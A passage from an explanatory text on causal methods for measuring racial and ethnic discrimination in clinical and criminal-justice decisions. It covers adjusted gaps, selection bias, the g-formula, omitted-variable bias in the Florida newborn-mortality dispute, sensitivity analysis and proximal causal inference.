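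One experiment can estimate all these effects if researchers assign cases to decision-makers at random and include every combination of features to which the chosen effect gives weight. Leavitt proves that the estimate can be valid even if race is not independent of the other features in the case files, though many researchers make it independent because they believe this prevents confounding. Those who do so and then take a plain average have chosen the all-else-equal effect, perhaps without realizing it. Cases in hospital records were not randomly assigned, so estimating any of these effects from them requires further assumptions.

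Leavitt shows how much the choice can matter by reanalysing a 2024 experiment by Zárate and colleagues. Hispanic adults in the US read about a politician, either a White man called Josh Martin or a Latino man called Josué Martínez, and heard him give a speech. The speech was in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with either an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded the speeches for both politicians. The listeners then rated the politician from 0 to 1.

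When the speech included Spanish, the ratings depended on the politician's accent and hardly at all on his ethnicity. With an American accent, both men scored 0.49. With a native accent, Martínez scored 0.62 and Martin 0.63. The all-else-equal effect of being Hispanic was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. To estimate the within-race effect, Leavitt weighted the accents by how common they were in each ethnic group among real candidates for the House of Representatives who had advertised in Spanish. Of the Anglo candidates, 96% had an American accent, while 83% of the Hispanic candidates had a native one. With these weights, the effect was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.15.

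Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward Hispanic candidates who campaign as Hispanic candidates typically do. A sceptic could reply, equally consistently with the data, that the voters simply like Spanish spoken with a native accent, since practically the whole 0.10 comes from the accent and an Anglo candidate who had it would benefit just as much. The finding of no preference when all else is equal applies only to the speeches with Spanish in them, because listeners preferred Martínez when the speech was entirely in English.

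If the cause is perceived race, researchers have less choice about which features to hold equal, because they control only the cue, such as a name, and not what people infer from it. In the campaign experiment, 35% of listeners thought Martin was Hispanic when he spoke native Spanish, compared with 8% when he spoke only English. A name may also suggest social class or foreignness. Leavitt's solution is to average over the people whose perception of race the cue would change, and to accept whatever other perceptions change with it. This gives a causal effect if the cue doesn't change anyone else's perceptions.

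### Race as a summary of other features

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the constructivists a different answer. Standard causal models require that researchers could, at least in principle, change each variable without directly changing the others. If names and schools are part of what race is, a model that treats race, name and school as separate variables breaks this rule. A model with separate variables for "red" and "crimson" would break it too, because an object can't stop being red and stay crimson.

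Mossé and colleagues therefore use two models. The lower-level model contains specific features, such as name, ancestry and address, while the higher-level model contains race. They map combinations of these features to races, just as crimson and scarlet both count as red.

The higher-level model works if it doesn't matter which lower-level change produces the change in race. A bird trained to peck at anything red meets this condition for colour, because it pecks at crimson and scarlet alike. But changing the university on a CV from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, might affect employers more or less than changing the name from Greg to Jamal. If so, "the effect of race" summarises several different effects, and researchers have to decide how to weight them.

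The two-level model makes it coherent to call race a cause even if race is a social construction. But it doesn't determine what to hold equal, which Mossé and colleagues agree is partly a moral question. They also point out that "because of her race" can mean that a patient would have had better treatment if she had belonged to another race, or if society had attached different conditions to her own race. A Black patient with poor insurance might get the same care as a White patient with poor insurance, yet still get worse care than she would in a society where being Black didn't make poor insurance more likely.

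### One patient and several effects of ethnicity

In an invented case, a doctor has to decide whether to refer a man with chest pain to a cardiologist. The doctor perceives him as Hispanic. The patient needs a Spanish interpreter, has Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and lives in a poor neighbourhood far from the hospital. His chance of a referral is 50%. The table gives the chance that the same doctor would refer a White man with identical symptoms and test results.

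| The White patient's other features | Chance of referral | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a Spanish interpreter, has Medicaid, lives in the same neighbourhood | 54% | 4 points |
| Speaks English, has Medicaid, lives in the same neighbourhood | 64% | 14 points |
| Speaks English, has private insurance, lives near the hospital | 84% | 34 points |

Each gap is an effect of ethnicity in Leavitt's sense. The 4-point gap is the direct effect, in which only perceived ethnicity changes. It would be hardest to estimate from records, because White patients who need a Spanish interpreter are rare. The doctor might also assume such a patient is Hispanic, as many listeners did with Martin.

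Jeong and colleagues ask whether ethnicity or clinical features changed a treatment. Insurance and language are not clinical features, so on the plainest reading their influence counts as part of ethnicity's, and the matching contrast is the 34-point gap. This mixed effect holds clinical features equal and lets the rest vary. A fully within-race effect would be wrong here because it would let severity vary too. In the earlier example, where doctors gave vasopressors according to severity alone, the within-race effect would be 12 points.

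Researchers who compare policies learned from clinical measurements alone are trying to measure something like the 34-point gap. Adding insurance and language to the inputs moves the comparison closer to the 4-point gap, so it changes the question even though it may look like a more careful adjustment.

The legal concept closest to the 4-point gap is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. US law typically forbids acting "because of" such a trait, and Greiner (2007) writes in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* that this wording suggests the need for a causal inquiry. In a 2020 employment case that Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court said its test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Gaebler and colleagues also think the effect of perceived race closely matches disparate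 treatment.

The match is imperfect, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider it a mistake to define disparate treatment this way. Gaebler and colleagues describe disparate treatment as involving animus or other discriminatory intent, whereas a doctor might refer fewer Hispanic patients without meaning to. People can also disagree about what counts as changing one thing. In the 2020 case, an employer had fired a gay man for his sexual orientation. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would have lost hers. A lawyer for the man with chest pain might similarly argue that the doctor used language as a stand-in for ethnicity, which would make the 14-point gap the relevant one.

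The US Institute of Medicine's 2003 report *Unequal Treatment* defines a health care disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to clinical needs, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. This is another mixed effect, and it holds patients' preferences equal as well as clinical features. If the Hispanic man had told the doctor that he would rather not see a cardiologist and the White man had not, the resulting difference in referrals would not be a disparity.

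Insurance is harder to classify. The definition, as Leavitt quotes it, also excludes differences due to "access-related factors". Taken literally, that phrase probably covers insurance and distance from the hospital, which would leave a disparity of 14 points. But Leavitt also describes a widely used 2006 method by McGuire and colleagues, which holds health status equal and lets socioeconomic status vary. If insurance and neighbourhood count as part of socioeconomic status, the disparity is 34 points.

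Holland's objection doesn't apply to claims about a model, because anyone can change the ethnicity entry that a learned policy receives. But we still have to choose which other entries, if any, to change with it. If a behaviour clone had learned this doctor's habits perfectly, changing the man's ethnicity entry alone would raise its predicted chance of a referral by 4 points, and changing his language, insurance and neighbourhood as well would raise it by 34.

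## When a treatment gap can be read as an effect of ethnicity

The 4-point gap for the man with chest pain depends on what his doctor would have done for a White patient with the same needs, which no hospital record contains. Researchers can instead calculate an adjusted gap from the records. This gap equals the average direct effect of perceived ethnicity if consistency, subset ignorability and overlap all hold.

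### From the adjusted gap to the effect

Let Y be the treatment decision (1 if the doctor gives the drug, 0 if not), Z the patient's perceived ethnicity (b for Black, w for White) and X the recorded features. M is 1 for patients who reached the decision, for instance because triage staff sent them to intensive care. Y(b) is the decision the doctor would make if they perceived the patient as Black, and Y(w) is the decision they would make if they perceived the same patient as White. E[A | B] is the average of A among patients for whom B is true.

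For patients with recorded features x, the adjusted gap is

E[Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1].

Overlap guarantees that both averages exist, because doctors perceive some patients with these features as Black and others as White. Under consistency, the decision a doctor made for a patient perceived as Black is that patient's Y(b), and the decision for a patient perceived as White is that patient's Y(w). The gap therefore equals

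E[Y(b) | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y(w) | Z = w, X = x, M = 1].

This still compares two different sets of patients. Under subset ignorability, Y(b) has the same average among the patients perceived as Black as among all patients with features x who reached the decision, and likewise for Y(w). Z can then drop out of both terms:

E[Y(b) | X = x, M = 1] − E[Y(w) | X = x, M = 1].

Both averages now cover the same patients, so the difference between them is the average of the individual differences:

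E[Y(b) − Y(w) | X = x, M = 1].

Gaebler and colleagues prove the result for all patients who reached the decision. They average the gap across values of x, weighting each value by the share of those patients who have features x. Because the weights are the same for both groups, the average is an all-else-equal effect in Leavitt's sense, where "all else" means the features in X.

The derivation uses perceived ethnicity, so a researcher who has only recorded ethnicity needs the two to match. Suppose doctors treat 80% of the patients they perceive as White and 60% of similar patients they perceive as Black. If they take a quarter of the patients recorded as Black to be White, and misjudge nobody else, they treat 65% of the patients recorded as Black, and the measured gap is 15 points instead of 20.

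### What the conditions demand of a hospital

Consistency requires a single answer to the question of what the doctor would do on perceiving this patient as Asian. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that distinctions within a racial category must therefore not change the decision. Suppose doctors treat 80% of the patients they perceive as White or Indian but only 50% of those they perceive as Chinese, and all the patients are equally ill. If a hospital's Asian patients are half Indian and half Chinese, the gap between White and Asian patients is 15 percentage points. If four in five of the Asian patients were Chinese, the gap would be 24 points with the same doctors. Consistency also fails when one patient's treatment depends on another's ethnicity, as it might when two people need the last free bed.

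Subset ignorability requires that, among patients with the same record, those perceived as Black and those perceived as White would have been treated at the same rate if doctors had perceived them all as the same ethnicity. This assumption fails in the earlier example, where doctors treat by blood pressure alone, the dataset omits blood pressure, and low pressure is 20 percentage points more common in one ethnic group. If low pressure were equally common in both groups, the assumption would hold despite the omission.

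Researchers can't check this condition from the same data, but they can sometimes compare their estimates with a trial's results. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025) used MIMIC-IV to estimate the effect of the protein albumin on deaths from sepsis, which earlier randomised trials had measured. Adjusting for more confounders brought the estimates closer to the trials' results. Researchers who study the effect of ethnicity on bedside decisions rarely have such a benchmark.

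Overlap would fail for sickle cell disease at a hospital that had treated only Black patients for it. The hospital's records, however complete, would contain no information about how its doctors would treat a White patient in a sickle cell crisis. Researchers can check overlap, unlike subset ignorability. Gaebler and colleagues did so in a study of criminal charges by training a model to predict race from the other features of each case. Predictions close to 0 or 1 would have revealed kinds of cases that rarely involved one of the races. Dropping such cases restores overlap, but the result then applies only to the remaining cases.

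### Predictions where there are no patients

A learned policy gives a treatment probability for any input, including combinations of features that never occurred in its training data. Suppose doctors treat 10% of patients with a severity score of 0, and the rate rises by 10 percentage points per step until it levels off at 60% at a score of 5, regardless of ethnicity. The White patients all have scores from 0 to 5, but some Black patients have a score of 8. A straight line fitted to the White patients gives a treatment probability of 90% at a score of 8. Since 60% of the Black patients with that score got the drug, they seem undertreated by 30 percentage points.

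A decision tree fitted to the same White patients would treat a score of 8 like the highest score it had seen and predict 60%, making the gap zero. Both models fit the White patients perfectly, so no test on White patients could show which one to believe. A neural network's prediction would depend on its design and training.

Adding features makes this problem worse, because it leaves fewer comparable patients for each combination. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, about eleven for every stay in MIMIC-IV. But adding features also makes subset ignorability more plausible, because less information is missing. Doutreligne and colleagues note that hourly measurements can help separate patients who are deteriorating fast from stable ones, but can also lead to "hazardous extrapolation from one group to another". They warn that adding the text of clinical notes may break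 overlap in the same way.

### The dispute over selected samples

The condition M = 1 in the derivation is central to a dispute about police records. Knox and colleagues asked whether officers use more force against minorities. The records include only people whom officers stopped, and officers may discriminate in deciding whom to stop. Suppose they stop White people only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop minorities whatever they are doing. The White people in the records are then more dangerous on average, so officers use force against a larger share of them than of the minorities they stop, and the records seem to show bias against White people.

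Adding more control variables may not solve this. For example, an officer's suspicion can affect both whether they stop someone and whether they use force, but it doesn't appear in the records. Even if suspicious behaviour is equally common in both groups, discriminatory stops make it unequally common among the people stopped, which statisticians call collider bias.

Gaebler and colleagues reply that researchers can still estimate the effect of race on the later decision if they take into account the order of events. In their example of arrest and charging, any discrimination by the officer comes before the prosecutor perceives anyone's race. If researchers have data on everything that affects the charging decision, they can compare similar files without knowing why officers arrested anyone. The remaining risk is the usual one, that the data omit a variable that matters.

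Gaebler and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which both officers and prosecutors discriminated. Being Black raised the chance of arrest and the chance of a charge after arrest by 20 to 40 percentage points each. Officers also wrote biased reports, and prosecutors considered only race, criminal history and the officer's report. The simulation produced 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each of 25 combinations of the two effects.

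When the analysis included all three facts, the estimates centred on the true effect on charging in every combination, however much the officers discriminated. Between 94% and 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. When Gaebler and colleagues left out the officer's report, the estimates were too low in every combination, and only 1% to 30% of the intervals contained the true value. The simulated Black people were less likely to have been seen dealing drugs, so their reports gave prosecutors less reason to charge them. Without the reports, this difference hid part of the discrimination. The simulation illustrates the theorem well, but it can't show that real prosecutors rely only on what researchers can see.

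Gaebler and colleagues then analysed real charging decisions for felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. In the comparison by race, which used 25,918 arrests, prosecutors charged 51% of Black and 50% of White arrestees. After adjustment for criminal history, the alleged offence and other details of the case, the rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black arrestees than for White arrestees (95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher). In a separate comparison of 34,871 arrests, the adjusted rate was 2.5 points higher for men than for women.

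They conclude that perceived race and gender had limited effects on charging in that county. This is a reasonable reading, but the data lacked some of the information prosecutors used, such as forensic evidence. In the sensitivity analysis, the effect could be over 13 points if the missing information was important enough. The researchers also had to infer from surnames which of the people recorded as White were Hispanic, and prosecutors may have perceived some of them differently.

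Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, call subset ignorability a "knife-edge" assumption. Suppose officers stop White people only for assault but stop minorities for jaywalking too. Subset ignorability then requires officers to be as ready to use force against a jaywalker as against someone committing assault. More generally, it requires different biases to cancel exactly. Randomly assigning people of different races to encounters with the police wouldn't guarantee that the assumption holds, because officers would still choose whom to stop.

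But Knox and colleagues also note that subset ignorability holds without a lucky cancellation if the groups were comparable to begin with and the earlier decision was not discriminatory, or if no unrecorded factor affects both decisions. They consider these situations implausible when one officer decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force. Gaebler and colleagues agree that discrimination is hard to measure in such cases, and name police use of force in particular. The objection is therefore strong against studies of force based on stop records, but much weaker against a study of prosecutors who see only a file that the researchers also have.

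The direction in which selection distorts the estimate is also uncertain. Knox and colleagues expect it to hide discrimination, because they assume that people stopped because of their race are, if anything, less likely to face force than people officers would have stopped anyway. The note *bias both ways* gives a counterexample with two types of officer. Diligent officers stop 60% of minorities and 50% of others, and use force against 20% of the minorities and 10% of the others they stop. Lazy officers stop only 20% of minorities and 10% of others, but use force against 90% of the minorities and 10% of the others they stop.

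If each type of officer has half of the encounters, the records show force against 37.5% of stopped minorities and 10% of others stopped, a gap of 27.5 percentage points. The true average effect of race on force among the people stopped is 25 points. The recorded gap is larger because lazy officers, who are more violent towards minorities, make a quarter of the minority stops but only a sixth of the others.

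### From triage to intensive care

Triage followed by intensive care has the same structure as arrest followed by charging. In an invented example, 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients arrive at an emergency department with sepsis. Half of each group are severely ill and half moderately ill. Triage staff send all the severely ill patients to intensive care, along with all the moderately ill White patients but only a fifth of the moderately ill Black patients. Intensive care doctors then give a vasopressor to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the moderately ill patients, regardless of ethnicity. No patient gets the drug outside intensive care.

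| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reached intensive care | 1,000 | 600 |
| Received a vasopressor | 500 | 420 |
| Rate among intensive care patients | 50% | 70% |
| Rate among all arrivals | 50% | 42% |

In the intensive care records, Black patients are 20 percentage points more likely to get the drug. If the records include severity, adjusting for it reduces the gap to zero, which is the correct effect of ethnicity on the intensive care doctors' decision. If severity is missing, the doctors seem to favour Black patients. They would seem to favour them by 10 points even if they were 10 points less likely to treat a Black patient at each level of severity. Across the triage and intensive care decisions, being perceived as Black lowers the chance of getting the drug by 8 points, all because of triage.

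Bias in the triage notes does not necessarily distort the estimate of how perceived ethnicity directly affects a later doctor's decision. Suppose triage nurses underrate how ill Black patients are, and an intensive care doctor relies on the nurses' scores and treats patients with the same score alike. Perceived ethnicity then has no direct effect on the doctor's decision, even though the nurses' bias still affects treatment through the scores. The simulated prosecutors were in the same position when they read biased police reports.

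Intensive care doctors see the patient as well as the file. A patient's laboured breathing may influence both the triage nurse and the doctor without either writing it down, which is the kind of shared, unrecorded factor that Knox and colleagues worry about. Subset ignorability would be easier to satisfy in a study of a doctor who decides remotely, using only the electronic record.

On the other hand, hospitals usually have records of the patients whom triage staff didn't send to intensive care, whereas police often have none of the people whom officers let pass. Researchers can therefore study triage directly, or calculate the combined effect of both decisions. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, offer a convenient formula for this:

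ratio for the whole process = ratio among those selected × (odds of being Black among those selected ÷ odds of being Black among everyone).

In the triage example, the ratio of treatment rates in intensive care is 70/50, or 1.4. The odds of being Black are 600 to 1,000 in intensive care and 1,000 to 1,000 among arrivals, so the correction is 0.6. Multiplying the two gives 0.84, which matches the ratio of treatment rates among all arrivals, 42% divided by 50%. The formula uses the ethnic mix of the arrivals, not their total number. Researchers can interpret the ratio as an effect of ethnicity only if they assume that the two groups were comparable on arrival, given any features they adjust for. The data also can't include people who never came to the hospital.

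### Today's decision and the whole course of care

In intensive care, a team makes many decisions about the same patient, and each can change the condition that the next one depends on. If unequal treatment yesterday made a patient sicker today, comparing patients who are equally sick today leaves out yesterday's inequality. Most learned treatment policies make this kind of comparison, even if their inputs include the patient's earlier treatments.

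Suppose White and Black patients arrive equally ill. On the first day, doctors give a drug to 80% of the White patients and 50% of the Black patients. Of the patients who get it, 20% are severely ill on the second day, compared with 60% of those who don't. The doctors then ventilate 90% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the mildly ill ones, regardless of ethnicity.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
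| Received the drug on day 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Severely ill on day 2 | 28% | 40% |
| Ventilated on day 2, if severe | 90% | 90% |
| Ventilated on day 2, if mild | 10% | 10% |
| Ventilated on day 2, overall | 32.4% | 42% |

The adjusted gap on the second day is zero, which correctly shows that ethnicity didn't affect that day's decisions. But being perceived as Black raised the chance of ending up on a ventilator by 9.6 percentage points. Someone who looked only at overall ventilation rates might think Black patients were getting more generous care.

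The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986, can estimate this cumulative effect. In its simplest form, as Doutreligne and colleagues explain, it uses a regression to predict each patient's outcome under every possible treatment. For care over several days, it follows patients forward from arrival and lets their severity respond to earlier treatment:

1. Start with the patients as they arrived, and suppose that doctors perceive all of them as White throughout.
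2. Use the first day's policy for White patients to find the probability of each treatment.
3. Use a model of how patients progress to find the probability of each level of severity on the second day, given the treatment.
4. Apply the second day's policy for White patients at each level of severity, and average over everything that could have happened.
5. Repeat the calculation with the policies for Black patients, and subtract.

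For perceived ethnicity z, the ventilation rate in the example is

Σₐ Σₛ P(A = a | z) · P(S = s | a) · P(V = 1 | s, z),

where A is treatment on the first day, S is severity on the second and V is ventilation. For White patients, the four possible combinations of treatment and severity contribute 14.4%, 6.4%, 10.8% and 0.8%, which add up to 32.4%. The same calculation gives 42% for Black patients. If patients arrived with different severities, the formula would also average over those, using the same mix of arrivals in both runs.

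The middle term, P(S = s | a), doesn't contain z because doctors' perception of ethnicity is assumed to affect severity only through the recorded treatment. If nurses also checked on Black patients less often and nobody recorded it, the calculation would leave out the resulting harm.

Behaviour clones can supply the two treatment policies, but the g-formula also needs a model of how treatment changes the patient's condition. Suppose doctors withheld the first day's drug from patients with an unrecorded lung disease, who were likely to become severely ill anyway. The drug would then look more effective than it is, and the estimated harm from withholding it from Black patients would be too large. An analysis of only the second day's decisions doesn't require a model of how patients became severely ill. Modelling errors are a bigger problem with hourly decisions, because an error in the patient's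 predicted condition at one hour carries over into the next.

Estimating the effect of ethnicity on a single later decision raises a different difficulty when the same team stays with the patient, because it requires imagining that doctors who have known the patient for a day suddenly perceive a different ethnicity. Knox and colleagues criticize a similar assumption about police stops, which they say amounts to forgetting a person's race after the stop and assigning it again at random. A change of shift offers a more natural comparison, because the incoming doctor first perceives the patient's ethnicity after the earlier treatment. Even then, the outgoing doctor may pass on information that isn't in the record.

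Gaebler and colleagues emphasise that where a "whole course" starts is itself a choice. Their data included 1,637 drug possession cases, in which prosecutors charged Black and White arrestees at nearly identical rates. Yet 62% of the people charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population, and an analysis that begins with the arrest can't explain why. Similarly, a cumulative effect measured from admission to intensive care would leave out the triage decisions that accounted for the entire 8-point loss in the earlier example.

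## Clinical information missing from the record

Doctors can see that a patient is confused or struggling to breathe, but the fields researchers use to learn a policy often omit this. If such a sign affects treatment and is more common in one ethnic group than another, subset ignorability fails. The adjusted gap then mixes any effect of ethnicity with the effect of the sign.

### How an unrecorded sign creates or hides a gap

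Suppose that, among patients with the same recorded severity, 50% of group W and 30% of group B have an unrecorded bedside sign. Clinicians treat 90% of patients with the sign and 50% of those without it, whatever their ethnicity. They therefore treat 70% of group W and 62% of group B. The gap after adjusting for recorded severity is 8 points, although ethnicity has no effect on anyone's treatment.

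A behaviour clone that didn't receive the sign would reproduce this gap, as in the earlier example of doctors who treat by unrecorded blood pressure. Data from more patients would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading 8-point gap.

Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. If ethnicity changes the chance of treatment equally with and without the sign, then

adjusted gap = direct effect + (effect of the sign on treatment) × (difference in how common the sign is).

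In the example, this is 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (Huang and McCartan, 2026) gives a general formula for linear models, in which the bias is also a product. An unrecorded sign therefore adds no bias if clinicians ignore it or if it is equally common in both groups.

The same bias can hide a real effect. Suppose the sign is more common in group B instead, with 50% of B and 30% of W having it. Clinicians treat W's patients as before, but treat B's patients 8 percentage points less often, treating 82% of those with the sign and 42% of those without it. Both groups then have a treatment rate of 62%, so the adjusted gap is zero and a clone would show no difference between the groups.

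If researchers know which group tends to be sicker than its records show, they can sometimes predict the direction of the bias. But several clinical signs may be unrecorded, and the biases from omitting them can add up or cancel out.

### Birth weight and newborn deaths in Florida

The same kind of error appears in a dispute over real hospital records from Florida, about whether Black newborns are more likely to survive when their doctor is Black. The dispute is about survival, not which treatments doctors choose, so it is no evidence of bias in treatment decisions.

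In 2020, Brad Greenwood and three colleagues published a study of 1.8 million births in Florida hospitals between 1992 and 2015. They classified doctors by race using photographs found online, and kept only cases in which both doctor and baby were Black or White. About 0.3% of White babies died in hospital, whatever their doctor's race. Among Black babies, 0.9% died under White doctors and 0.4% under Black doctors.

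The researchers then adjusted for insurance, the date, the hospital, the individual doctor and the 65 most common diagnoses among newborns. The apparent benefit of having a Black doctor fell from 0.49 percentage points to 0.13, which was still about a sixth of Black newborns' death rate. They warned that an omitted variable might bias the result. The study nevertheless became influential, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited it in her dissent in the 2023 Supreme Court case on affirmative action.

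Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, obtained the same data and noticed that the 65 diagnoses included none for a birth weight below 1,500 grams. Babies this small are rare, but nationally they accounted for 66% of deaths among White newborns and 81% among Black newborns in 2007. The diagnosis was missing because the coding system splits it into 30 codes, none common enough to make the list.

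Borjas and VerBruggen reproduced the original result almost exactly, then replaced the 65 diagnoses with very low birth weight. The table gives the estimated effect of having a Black doctor on Black babies' death rate, in percentage points.

| Health conditions in the model | Adjusting also for insurance | Adjusting also for insurance, date, hospital and doctor |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.471 | −0.131 |
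| The 65 most common diagnoses | −0.350 | −0.136 |
| Birth weight under 1,500 g, as one yes-or-no variable | −0.121 | −0.033 |
| Birth weight under 1,500 g, as 30 separate codes | −0.109 | −0.014 |

After all the other adjustments, adding the 65 diagnoses made practically no difference, while adding the single variable for birth weight removed three-quarters of the effect. Neither of the last two estimates in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. *Do Black Newborns Fare Better with Black Doctors?* (Borjas and VerBruggen, 2024) also reports a model with all 4,050 diagnoses in the data, which gave −0.027. That model is harder to interpret because some diagnoses, such as infections caught in hospital, may result from the doctor's care. Birth weight is settled before the doctor takes over, so it doesn't have this problem.

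The omitted-variable formula accounts for the change well. Among babies with White doctors, 3.4% of Black newborns and 1.1% of White newborns had a very low birth weight. Among babies with Black doctors, the figures were 1.4% and 1.3%. Very low birth weight raised the chance of death by about 18 percentage points, whether the doctor was Black or White. Leaving it out therefore biases the comparison by about 18 × (0.002 − 0.023), or −0.38 points, which is most of the raw difference of −0.49 points.

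After adjusting for birth weight, a statistically significant effect of −0.12 remained until Borjas and VerBruggen also compared babies within the same hospital. The data don't rule out a small benefit. The standard error of the −0.014 estimate is 0.034, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.05, and a reduction of 0.08 points would be a tenth of Black newborns' death rate. Borjas and VerBruggen stress that their data come from one state, and that having a doctor of the same race may matter more where patients need to trust a doctor's advice.

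The original researchers supplied their data on doctors' race and commented on a draft of the new paper. According to Medical Brief's *Study debunks theory of black babies' risks with white doctors*, which draws on a report in The Economist, they say that people wrongly took their study as evidence for matching newborns to doctors by race, or of White doctors' animus against Black babies. This reply doesn't address birth weight. In a commentary published alongside the new paper, the economist Theodore Joyce suggested that the original researchers and their reviewers may have missed birth weight partly because it was technically hard to extract from the data.

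Anyone who builds a learned policy can make the same mistake by keeping only the most common diagnoses as inputs. Even a long list of inputs is not enough if it leaves out the few conditions that strongly affect the treatment decision and differ between the ethnic groups.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Researchers could adjust for very low birth weight because it was in the Florida data, but they can't adjust for a bedside sign that nobody wrote down. They can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a gap, and then judge whether such a factor is plausible.

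The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, does this with ratios. Suppose a hidden factor is a times as common in one group as in the other, and makes treatment b times as likely. The largest ratio between the groups' treatment rates that it can produce is ab/(a + b − 1). Setting a equal to b and solving for the value that just produces the observed ratio, RR, gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

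In the bedside example, RR is 70/62, or 1.13, and the E-value is about 1.5. A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole gap if it were 1.5 times as common in group W and made treatment 1.5 times as likely. The sign in the example is 1.67 times as common in W and makes treatment 1.8 times as likely, so it is more than strong enough to explain the gap.

When treatment is common, the E-value depends on whether researchers count the patients who were treated or those who weren't. Clinicians leave 38% of group B untreated and 30% of group W, a ratio of 1.27 with an E-value of about 1.85. This makes the gap look harder to explain away than counting treated patients does, though the patients are the same. A factor can also explain the gap when one of its two ratios is below the E-value. Patients without the sign are only 1.4 times as common in group B, but they are five times as likely to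 go untreated as patients with it, which is enough to explain the whole gap.

The robustness value, which Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett introduced in 2020, is the equivalent for linear regression. It measures a hidden factor by how much of the remaining variation it explains in ethnicity and in treatment, after accounting for the recorded features. If f² is the share of the variation in treatment that ethnicity explains, divided by the share it leaves unexplained, then the robustness value for reducing the gap to zero is

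RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

In the bedside example, if the two groups are equally large, ethnicity explains 0.7% of the variation in treatment and the robustness value is about 8%. A factor that explained 8% of the variation in both ethnicity and treatment could eliminate the gap, but one that explained less than 8% of each could not. The actual sign explains only 4% of the variation in ethnicity, but it can still eliminate the gap because it explains 17% of the variation in treatment.

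Neither calculation can establish whether such a factor exists. Researchers often judge this by asking whether anything unrecorded could matter as much as a recorded variable, such as blood pressure. If the recorded variables are poorly chosen, this comparison can make a strong hidden factor seem implausible, as the Florida study shows. Greenwood's team found in a sensitivity test that hidden factors would have to be 77% as strong as the recorded ones to erase the effect. When the test started from a model with more adjustments, hidden factors had to be 55% stronger than the recorded ones, comfortably above the usual threshold of equal strength. Yet one omitted condition predicted death better than all 65 recorded diagnoses together.

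### Using two sets of measurements in place of hidden health

Proximal causal inference attempts to correct the bias instead of estimating how large it could be. Researchers can't see a patient's true state of health, but they may have two sets of measurements that partly reflect it, which the method uses to make the correction. Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis used this approach in *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference* to estimate how a patient's race, sex or income affects a diagnosis other than through the patient's health.

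One set contains measurements that may influence the diagnosis, such as blood tests. The other contains measurements that don't influence it, such as answers to a research questionnaire about sleep and pain that the doctor never sees. In its simplest linear form, the method has two steps:

1. Predict the blood tests from the questionnaire answers and the patient's race.
2. Estimate how the diagnosis depends on race and on the predicted blood tests.

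The first step helps because a blood test measures health with some error, so adjusting for it directly removes only part of the difference in health between groups. The errors in a blood test should be unrelated to the errors in a questionnaire. Whatever the two share should therefore come from the patient's health, and the prediction isolates that part.

This reasoning works only if the questionnaire answers do not affect the diagnosis, race affects the blood tests only through health, and the blood tests cover every relevant aspect of hidden health. Liu and colleagues also assume that the main relationships are linear. In a simulation that satisfied these assumptions, with a true bias of 0.5, their method gave estimates of 0.54 and 0.53 for two kinds of data. Ordinary regression on all the measurements gave 1.10 and 1.39.

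They then applied the method to the UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 people, testing 102 combinations of a personal attribute and a diagnosis. When they used all the available measurements, the data failed their tests of the assumptions. An algorithm then searched for subsets of measurements that would pass, and found them for 34 of the combinations. The researchers recommend doing this search on separate data, but they used the same data for both steps because they only wanted to demonstrate the method.

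Some results matched earlier research. Clinicians' bias seemed to make women less likely than men to be diagnosed with heart disease (an estimate of −0.19). But bias also seemed to make doctors more likely to diagnose chronic kidney disease in Black patients (+0.14). Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite, because many doctors at the time used a race-based formula that missed kidney disease in Black patients. The combination of race and kidney disease only just passed one of the tests, scoring 23.3 against a minimum of 23.1.

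The kidney result may well reflect a difference in health that the measurements did not capture. The Biobank took most of its measurements once, when people enrolled, and the diagnosing doctors may never have seen them. Removing a small number of unusual patients also made the apparent bias much smaller. The study is best read as a demonstration, which is how its authors present it.

In intensive care, the first set could be the vital signs on the doctor's screen. The second could be the results of a blood test that staff took before the decision but got back after it. The vital signs would be unsuitable if ethnicity affected them other than through health, for example through a faulty device or unequal treatment earlier in the stay.

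If its assumptions fail, proximal inference can be biased too, and Huang and McCartan prove that hidden confounding can amplify the error from an unsuitable measurement. When they compared methods on data about whether police surveillance discouraged individual protest in Communist Poland, ordinary adjustment gave an effect of −0.30 standard deviations and proximal inference gave −0.63. The data aren't enough to determine which estimate is closer to the truth, because that depends on which assumptions are less wrong.

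### Data from before a treatment existed

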